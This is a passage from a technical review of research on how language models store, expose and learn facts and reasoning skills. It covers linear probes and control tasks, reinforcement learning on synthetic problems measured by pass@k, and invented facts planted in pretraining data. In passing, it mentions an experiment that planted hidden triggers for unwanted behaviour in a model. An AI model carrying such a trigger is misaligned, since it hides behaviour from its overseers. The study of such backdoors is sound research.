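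The probes also help explain why different kinds of variety in the text affected question answering so differently. The table compares probe accuracy at the first position, before any attribute appears in the text, with average accuracy on the questions.

| Pretraining text | Employer read at first position | Birth city read at first position | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | about 2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
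| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 44.6% | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 97.0% | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |

Rewording alone did almost nothing for the employer, which still had four attributes in front of it. Shuffling moved it to the name.

Some probe results look better than they are. In the basic version, the probe's accuracy for universities at the first position was 38%, but guessing achieves 37% because so many of the names start with the same word.

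### Reading facts from the name alone

The position probe still depends on the wording of the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li's name probe gives the model only a person's full name between a start marker and an end marker. It reads the last layer at the end marker, so it can succeed only if the model connects the attribute directly to the name.

Across versions of the pretraining text, this probe's accuracy closely followed accuracy on the questions. This also held for the BERT-like model. Adding celebrities to the corpus also made facts about the other people easier to read from their names.

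The two measures are not fully independent, because both the probe and LoRA fine-tuning have to learn from some people how to get from a name to an attribute, then do the same for others. Their agreement rules out the possibility that the models had stored the answers but could not handle the question format or put the answer into words. A fact that both measures miss may still be retrievable in another way. The basic model could recite the biographies, so its weights contained the employers even when neither measure could retrieve them from the name.

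### When a probe finds more than the model says

In ordinary models, probes often suggest that the model knows more than its answers show. *Inside-Out* trained a probe to read the model's activations for a question together with a proposed answer and judge whether the answer is correct. The training data excluded the test facts and consisted mostly of questions the model could answer, so that the activations would contain something to learn from. The paper then measured how often the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

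On about 1,700 questions, the probe did better than every ranking based on the model's output probabilities, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first. Such cases made up 9% of all questions.

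This probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe only has to recognise an answer it is given. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference without using probes. Models were worse at reversed questions than at direct ones, but no worse when they could pick the answer from a list. The researchers suggest that a model can recall some seemingly hidden facts in the right context. So even if a probe does better than the model on one set of questions, a different prompt might still get the model to recall the answers.

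Comparing the two scores directly can also mislead. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For entities that appear exactly once in that text, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a linear probe scored 84%. The tasks differ, since the model chooses among four options while the probe judges whether answers are correct, so the gap doesn't show that the model hides 30% of these facts. Ye and colleagues warn that the scores are not directly comparable and rely on rankings instead. The probe also did slightly worse on common entities, at 82%, although the model answered 87% of those questions correctly.

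A probe that judges single answers may also be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can represent an answer as doubtful without representing the correct one. *Inside-Out* reduces this problem by ranking many candidate answers to the same question.

### When a probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to produce the right labels with little help from the network it is supposed to measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to check for this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

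They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached much of its real-task score by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

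The correction can change conclusions about the model as well as the probe. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Subtracting a probe's control-task score removes more than the probe's own contribution, because that score also depends partly on the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. Control tasks are still useful for catching false positives. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used them to reject six apparent successes at reading the colours of objects. The probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses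 more than 82% of the time, but they relied on how common each colour was.

Planted facts avoid much of this problem. A probe that memorises the employers of some invented people cannot use them to predict the employers of others, so testing it on new people serves most of the purpose of a control task. As another check, the same kind of probe scored close to chance on the same kind of facts in the basic biography model.

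Random facts also avoid a problem that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) identified in vision models. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe could recover two hidden coordinates from an untrained network almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. An untrained network can preserve information already in its input, such as an object's position in a picture, but it has no information about which employer someone assigned to a name at random. With real facts, the input may contain some of the information, because a town's name may hint at its country.

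Even a sound probe shows only that the information is available. The model may not use that information when it makes predictions, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. One test is to remove the directions the probe reads and see whether the model's performance changes.

### When a linear probe misses a stored fact

A linear probe can miss information that a model encodes non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A more powerful probe is also more likely to learn the task itself, so it needs a stricter control.

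Nadaf tested decoders on ten cases in which adding a vector to a model's activations made it perform a task correctly. Before the vector was added, the answers could not be decoded by applying the model's output layer to the activations at any layer. A non-linear probe, checked with a control task, could decode them in five cases. In the other five, every decoder failed.

In those five cases, the activations may not have contained the answers until the added vector caused the model to compute them. A model stores facts in its weights, but probes read its activations, and a fact may need the right context to appear there. This happens in the basic biography model, where a probe can read the employer only after the attributes that lead to it.

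### Readable facts as a base for new ones

A model may also recall a fact reliably but be unable to use it to learn something new. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and they call facts that support further learning active. They designed an experiment with continents and animals to distinguish the two. A model learns that Paris goes with "crab" and must extend this to Munich, another European city.

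The 11 models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the 70 relations included the city where a company has its headquarters. The new pairings were presented as details from a novel, to avoid teaching the models false claims about the world. After 20 passes, every model got all the pairings in its training data right, so any differences on the remaining subjects came from how well each model generalised.

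Mehri and Schütze measured how readable a relation was in the model before fine-tuning. They gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and recorded its activations at "Paris". They compressed these to the 16 directions in which the activations varied most and trained a linear probe to predict the continent. They tested the probe on held-out places, which they did not use to choose the layer, and gave each continent equal weight in the score. They then subtracted the score from always guessing the most frequent answer. The compression leaves the probe less room to memorise, similar to the restrictions that Hewitt and Liang found useful.

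Relations with high scores might generalise well for simpler reasons, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text, the number of answers, and the number of training subjects. With all four controls, the correlation between readability and generalisation fell from 0.87–0.92 to 0.70–0.82. The correlation between recall and generalisation was 0.63–0.74, and it fell to 0.40–0.58 after they controlled for readability. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories hardly changed the result in the one model they tested this way.

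The models' mistakes also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. Each animal stands for a continent, so a wrong animal shows which continent the model had in effect chosen. The probe's top three answers included 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. For the original model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

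The strength of the correlation is less surprising given that the probe and the fine-tuned model do almost the same task. Both learn to sort the same places into groups and then have to sort new ones, and only the names of the groups differ. Recall involves no such learning, which may be partly why it predicts less well.

The controls are imperfect too. Mehri and Schütze measured recall with one prompt per relation and a restricted set of answers, and they took word frequencies from Dolma, a public corpus, as a stand-in for what each model had read. They also did not test whether changing how readable a fact was would change generalisation. With planted facts, researchers could test this by training one model on fixed biographies and another on varied biographies of the same facts, then teaching both models a new relation based on those facts.

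### Which measure supports which claim

Researchers need different tests to determine whether a model stored a planted fact, whether questions can extract it, and whether it can support new learning. A probe can provide evidence about all three, but a failed probe means something different in each case.

| Claim | Most direct test | What a linear probe adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model stored the fact | Ask it to complete the original text | Success on new people is good evidence of storage. Failure is not evidence of absence. |
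| Questions can extract the fact | Fine-tune on questions about some people and test on others | The name probe shows whether the model links the fact to the name. Reasoning or another kind of training might still reach a fact that it misses. |
| New facts can build on it | Teach a related new fact and test whether it extends to other subjects | Readability before fine-tuning predicts success, but researchers have not shown that it causes it. |

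The completion test matters most for deciding whether a fine-tuning gain was elicitation or new learning. The basic biography model passes this test, so if further training made it answer questions about the same facts, that would be elicitation. Someone who used only the name probe would mistake the same gain for new learning.

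## Synthetic reasoning tasks: what reinforcement learning adds to a known starting point

Researchers can easily check whether a pretraining text states an invented person's employer. It is harder to tell whether the text has taught a reasoning skill, because a model that has learned separate steps may combine them to solve a problem unlike any in the text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine steps in this way or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. Generated problems help to settle the question because researchers know which steps and combinations the model has practised.

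### Conflicting results

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The results in programming were similar, and luck is unlikely to explain them because a guess almost never passes every test of a program. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions widened that range.

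In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on maths documents and three sets of solved problems. Each set had a recognisable format, two with solutions in code and one with solutions in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one run, the smaller model switched almost entirely to a single code format during its first time through the questions. Most of the gain in pass@1 came with the switch, and pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of the run.

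The model usually settled on the format in which it was already most accurate. But when the pretraining text contained twice as much of a less accurate format, the model settled on that one and scored lower. The larger model, pretrained on the same mixture, mostly answered in ordinary language. These results show that pretraining text influences a model's style of answering. They are less informative about unfamiliar problems, because the solved problems were derived from GSM8K's training questions.

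Two other groups chose tasks that pretraining was unlikely to have covered. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems with the definitions visible, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each function does. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that combine two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)).

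The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no complete solution in 128 attempts per problem. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because every attempt got zero reward. The researchers therefore first rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. After they switched to rewarding complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. On a separate task, simulating bouncing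 balls, models trained this way handled harder and recombined problems but did much worse when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

Neither group controlled pretraining. Llama's pretraining data did not include func_16, but it probably included a lot of code in which one function acts on the output of another.

### Turning a graph into a word problem

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled both stages. (Xiang Yue is not the Yue who led the pass@k study.) Their program generates a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose arrows link each quantity to those that depend on it. It then fills in numbers and puts the graph into words. The table shows a small graph from part of one of their school problems, next to an illustrative version about a zoo.

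| Quantity | Rule | School wording | Zoo wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | Westhaven City has 3 public high schools. | The zoo has 3 lions. |
| b | u | It has as many elementary schools as public high schools. | It has as many elephants as lions. |
| h | 2 | It has 2 regional medical schools. | It has 2 bears. |
| t | u + b + h | How many schools does it have in total? | How many animals does it have in total? |

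The solution follows the graph in order, first finding that b is 3 and then that t is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The rule that the total is the sum of the three kinds of school isn't in the text, so the model has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, which they formally define as the number of arrows in the graph. This graph has four arrows, one from u to b and one to t from each of the other three quantities.

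A second program scores each solution by converting the model's written steps back into a graph. A solution passes only if every required quantity depends on the right quantities and has the right value, and the final answer is correct. Extra steps do not count against the model. Checking the steps removes most of the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on ordinary maths problems. The reward in the main experiments depended only on the answer. Adding step checks to the reward raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

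### Problems longer than any in pretraining

The model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of generated problems, each with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, this base model solved nearly all new problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on about 200,000 problems, drawn from a different range of difficulty in each run.

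On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the training problems came from. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and at 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less effective, and the reward soon stopped rising.

The flat pass@128 on shorter problems is consistent with reinforcement learning only sharpening existing skills, but it is weak evidence for that. The base model already scored close to 100%, so the score had almost no room to rise even if the model had also learned something new.

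Training on the hardest problems failed because the model solved them too rarely. The training method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it needs at least one success in each group of attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, its pass@128 on that problem is 47%, but a group of six attempts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, contains a success only 3% of the time. Successes were even rarer on problems with 17 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range between too easy and too hard the model's "edge of competence".

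The pretraining mixture also affected how much the model gained from reinforcement learning. When problems near the top of the pretraining range made up about 20% of the text, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points. When their share was larger, the base model started out better and gained less.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach harder problems with mid-training, which continues ordinary next-word training on a narrower set of texts, here mostly worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. They divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning was better on problems with 15 to 20. A combination beat reinforcement learning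 alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends choosing mid-training data not only for its immediate effect on scores but also for the skills that later reinforcement learning will need.

### Familiar reasoning in an unfamiliar setting

The second main experiment changed the subject of the problems. The pretraining text contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but its school problems had only two operations each. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in the text from 0% to 10%. They then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

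When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skill to school problems. With 1%, the skill transferred even to school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had never seen a long school problem in pretraining, so it must have combined the vocabulary of short school problems with the reasoning it had learned from zoo problems. Its correct solutions to school problems with up to 10 operations mostly had the same structure as zoo problems, while its solutions to longer school problems more often had different structures.

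The share of school problems needed in pretraining depends on how many operations they involve and on the reinforcement learning data, so 1% is not a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and 1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens. In a further experiment, where the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough for the skill to carry over substantially, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. But a 1% share of two-operation school problems in pretraining was not enough when school problems made up only 0% or 1% of the reinforcement learning data. Raising their share of the reinforcement learning data to about 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

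The 0% condition is also more extreme than anything an ordinary model is likely to face. That model was pretrained only on zoo problems, so it had to learn what the school problems meant as well as how to solve them. The words of a new task almost always appear somewhere in a large language model's training data. A later section covers reinforcement learning on a model trained only on school-level text, which is closer to an ordinary model's situation.

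### How far the reconciliation holds

Zhang and colleagues argue that the studies conflict because their tasks differed in difficulty. In their view, Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues saw no gain at high k because pretraining had already covered their tasks well, while Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues chose tasks it had barely covered.

This argument fits *Echo Chamber*, whose corpus is known. For the models that Yue and colleagues tested, heavy coverage is plausible but has to be assumed. The argument also doesn't explain why their base models overtook the trained ones at high k, since pass@128 stayed level in the controlled experiment. Zhao and colleagues could keep pass@64 stable by increasing the penalty for moving away from the base model, so the decline at high k may depend partly on training settings.

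The Manufactoria puzzles lie beyond the edge of competence, since the base model never solved one. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on them, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, but the model could learn them when the reward included partial credit. What a model can learn therefore depends on the reward as well as the difficulty of the problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar case with chains of four string functions. With direct reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed below 3%. A model that had first practised on combined examples started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to about 50%.

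Easier training problems can help too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework of Zhang and colleagues and measured accuracy on the hardest problems, level 20. Training only on that level gave 43% accuracy, an even mix of levels 1 to 20 gave 85%, and a mix that stopped at level 17 gave 79%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, showed the same pattern on a similar task, with 53% after training on only the hardest problems and 96% after training on a mix.

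They also prove a version of this result for a simplified one-layer model that must follow a chain of links to its end. If enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the time needed to learn the task grows polynomially with the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that solving one required the answer to another, and tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on chains of three problems. The smallest model reached 69% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. The largest reached 78%, compared with 58%. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found no such extension to longer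 combinations when models with up to 32 billion parameters wrote programs that transform grids. Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples without shortcuts taught the models to combine operations, and reinforcement learning only maintained that ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested one family of arithmetic problems on one small model, with k set at 128. Later work supports their finding that the model needs some successes on its training problems to learn from, but does not establish that pretraining coverage explains the whole dispute.

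### When combining known steps is new learning

The problems with 15 to 20 operations all use arithmetic the base model already knew. A jump in pass@128 from near zero may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right with a fixed probability, and its errors are independent. The table shows the effect of raising that probability from 70% to 90%.

| Problem and score | Each step right 70% of the time | Each step right 90% of the time |
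|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, pass@1 | 3% | 35% |
| 10 steps, pass@128 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 20 steps, pass@1 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 20 steps, pass@128 | 10% | nearly 100% |

This calculation matches the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. On short problems, pass@1 rises and pass@128 barely changes, while on long ones pass@128 rises sharply, even though the model in the calculation has learned no new way to combine steps. Real errors are not independent, and the actual model may have learned more than this. But its pretraining had already taught it to chain up to ten operations, so longer chains are a weak example of a new skill.

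After reinforcement learning on single string functions, Yuan and colleagues' model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If combining functions added no errors, it would have scored about 81% on pairs and 73% on combinations of three. Instead, it scored below 25% on pairs and close to zero on combinations of three. Training on pairs raised these scores to 64% and 27%. After this training, the model less often ignored part of a combination or misread how the functions were related, and most of its remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

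Other studies also find that practising skills separately is often not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on those skills alone may not prepare a model to combine them.

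In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that a large pretrained model like Llama may already have learned how to combine functions in general, in which case reinforcement learning only amplified that ability. They therefore pretrained a small model from scratch on random sequences of steps in an invented system of rewriting rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol and was rewarded for reaching it in the correct format.

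After reinforcement learning, the model took valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in its pretraining text, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of passing through "bc". On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it solved some within 16. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, brought faster gains at first, but they soon levelled off. With this method, the model learns to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that did not prevent success. With reinforcement learning, it also learns from failed attempts, where invalid steps are more common.

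Problems in this experiment were hard because each answer was limited to 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution. A base model with a higher limit might have found that solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model learned new shortcuts than that it learned to solve problems that were previously beyond it.

The shortcuts also depended on how the pretraining text was arranged. They emerged when it contained long runs of reducing steps, but a corpus with a similar proportion of reducing steps in shorter runs gave much poorer results. As with the school problems, the base model needed the right kind of training examples, and the amount alone did not predict success.

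Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits per level and 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved such circuits in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required. This suggests that it had learned more than a list of rewarded answers.

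Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains without the model learning a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none developed a new one.

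A combination of steps can reasonably count as new learning if the base model can carry out each step but cannot combine them, even with many attempts and enough room to write. No experiment here fully meets this standard. The string-function tasks come close, but the model's earlier training is unknown. The rewriting-rule tasks remove that uncertainty, but they limit answer length, so the base model may not have had enough room to write.

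### What pass@k can diagnose

Pass@k does not show what a model's pretraining corpus contained. The base model of Zhang and colleagues solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations, although its pretraining text had none of that length. By the reasoning of Yue and colleagues, any later gain on those problems would count as elicitation. That is right in the sense that the model could already solve them, but it would be wrong to infer that the model had seen problems like them. An evaluator worried about misuse usually needs to know whether the model could already solve a problem.

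A score of zero is harder to interpret because it can depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, its expected pass@128 is 12% and its expected pass@1,024 is 64%. Abdulsalam and colleagues used 16 problems at each level. Even if a model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of them, its average success rate could still be about 1 in 5,500. Li and Liu's formula implies that reweighting could in principle make even such a rare answer dominant, particularly with the very small penalty (β = 0.001) that Zhang and colleagues used, but in practice the model must first produce the answer during training.

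Averages can hide real gains as well. If the base model solves most of a benchmark's problems within k attempts, an improvement on the remaining few barely affects the average. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion" and suggest that it accounts for part of the evidence that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. They recommend reporting results by difficulty.

Pass@k does not show how a model's solutions have changed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and represents each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. During reinforcement learning, models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and continued to struggle with trees that were deeper on the right. Two models with the same pass@k could therefore have learned to combine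 calculations in different ways.

Pass@k is a more reliable predictor of whether reinforcement learning will work. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at successive points in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and the base model's pass@k indicated when it would succeed. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise developers to train on problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves when given many. The prediction holds when the model is rewarded only for complete solutions. On the Manufactoria puzzles, a model with a pass@128 of zero failed under that reward, as predicted, but reached a nearly perfect score after a period of training with partial credit.

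## Facts planted in an otherwise ordinary pretraining run

It is unclear how closely models trained almost entirely on synthetic biographies or generated word problems behave like ordinary models. Researchers can instead insert invented facts into an ordinary pretraining corpus. They choose when and how often each invented passage appears, and measure recall as training continues. The model cannot have seen the facts before, and it has to learn them amid billions of words of unrelated text, as it does with real facts.

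In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, except that one model's corpus also contained planted passages, including templated biographies. The researchers randomly chose how often each passage appeared, from 0 to 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed web documents that matched a planted passage. Together, the planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

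### Fictional passages in OLMo's training text

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of training from scratch by resuming the pretraining of OLMo, whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. They used checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, saved after between about 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training.

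GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Chang and colleagues inserted 40 of them into the pretraining data once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and the last 40 ten times with new wording each time. Repeated insertions were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. The model then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

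To track learning, they gave the model 1,800 unfinished sentences and measured the probability it assigned to the correct ending. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some were paraphrases, and others required the model to combine several statements.

The probability of the correct ending jumped soon after each insertion and then fell until the next one. The model gained more from each insertion than it lost before the next, so knowledge accumulated. The jumps were largest for the original sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. They were also larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but they did not grow as pretraining progressed. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that longer pretraining helps because more facts appear often enough to be learned, not because the model gets better at learning each one.

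Forgetting slowed over time. If R is the share of the improvement that the model still retains, its change between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak is roughly

ΔR = −a log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

When the model saw identical passages in the middle of pretraining, it lost a quarter of its improvement on the original sentences between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000 (a = 0.25). Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones, but the model usually forgot them faster, and the two ended up at a similar level.

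If the line continues, the improvement disappears after about 105 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact that appears in its training data less often than some threshold, however long it trains. With a batch size of 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, the estimate fell to about 2.8 billion tokens, so they conclude that large batches protect against forgetting. But a smaller batch means fewer tokens per step, and the difference is much smaller when counted in steps: about 25,000 for the large batch and 11,000 for the small one. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 1,500 steps that the researchers observed, and the small-batch run started with a reset optimiser, the part of the training program that carries information from one update to the next.

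Chang and colleagues measured how probabilities change but did not test the text the model generated, so their study does not show whether the model could answer a question after ten exposures.

### Why counting exposures is not enough

Models can learn very different amounts from the same number of exposures. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on the 100-billion-token corpus memorised passages better than models trained on the larger corpus, even when the passages appeared the same number of times. They also trained six more models with the passages inserted at different phases of training, and found that a model could forget passages it stopped seeing.

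The share of planted text is no better a guide. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into other training text. As their share r fell, the number of steps needed to reach a target accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r, so longer training barely helped when the share was low. Even at a fixed share, the number of times each document is repeated can vary. In *FictionalQA* (2025), invented text makes up about 5% of every batch, so the model sees each document in a small collection more often than each document in a large one.

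### Adjusting a fact's frequency during training

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) controlled how well the model knew the facts and let the number of exposures vary. This was one of ten experiments they ran together while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They used four of the fictional passages from Chang and colleagues, had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and wrote four questions about each passage.

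Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answers. It compared this with a target that rose in a straight line:

target at step s = 0.08 × s / 100,000

Halfway through training, for example, the target was 0.04. The algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if the measured value was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the value was more than 5% above. These adjustments caused temporary spikes, so Bordt and Pawelczyk later limited each one to 256 texts and then to 64.

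The measured value rose with the target but was noisy. It ended at 0.05, well short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of factual questions about the passages correctly without any examples. The algorithm had inserted 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. This is about 6.5 million tokens per passage, far more text than the ten copies that Chang and colleagues used. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that the paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text.

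This method can help researchers test whether a diagnostic such as pass@k mistakes weakly known facts for absent ones. If they insert every fact 100 times, some may end up well known and others almost unknown, and the error rate will depend on that unknown mixture. With frequency control, they could aim for a probability of 1% for one group of facts and 10% for another before fine-tuning, then count the errors in each group. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not do this, and their algorithm would need to track each fact separately because it controlled only the average over four passages.

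A drawback of frequency control is that harder facts receive more exposures, so two facts with the same measured probability may differ in how often and in how many wordings they appeared in training. The algorithm relies on answers to questions, so it would also keep inserting a fact that the model had already stored but could not extract.

### Testing for interference

Running ten experiments in one model saves a lot of computation, but one experiment might change the result of another. Besides planting facts, the experiments included adding benchmark answers to the corpus, planting hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, and adding arithmetic problems. All ten together changed 1.8% of the training data.

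Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether their ten experiments interfered with one another. They briefly continued training a partly trained model with the data from one experiment, which made up about 1% of the text, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment, then inserted all the data at once. They had first checked that the method could detect a known connection. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects between their own experiments.

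The test would detect strong, direct interference but could miss effects that build up over a full run. It was also unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which concerned completing texts the model had never seen in full. Reassuringly, the run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and the model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched, compared with 55.51% for a model trained on the same data without the experiments.

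### Rewriting documents as blogs, textbooks and questions

The same knowledge usually appears on the web in several kinds of text. A research paper, for example, may lead to tutorials, blog posts and forum discussions, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) call auxiliary views. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, they tested whether auxiliary views help a model learn more than paraphrases do.

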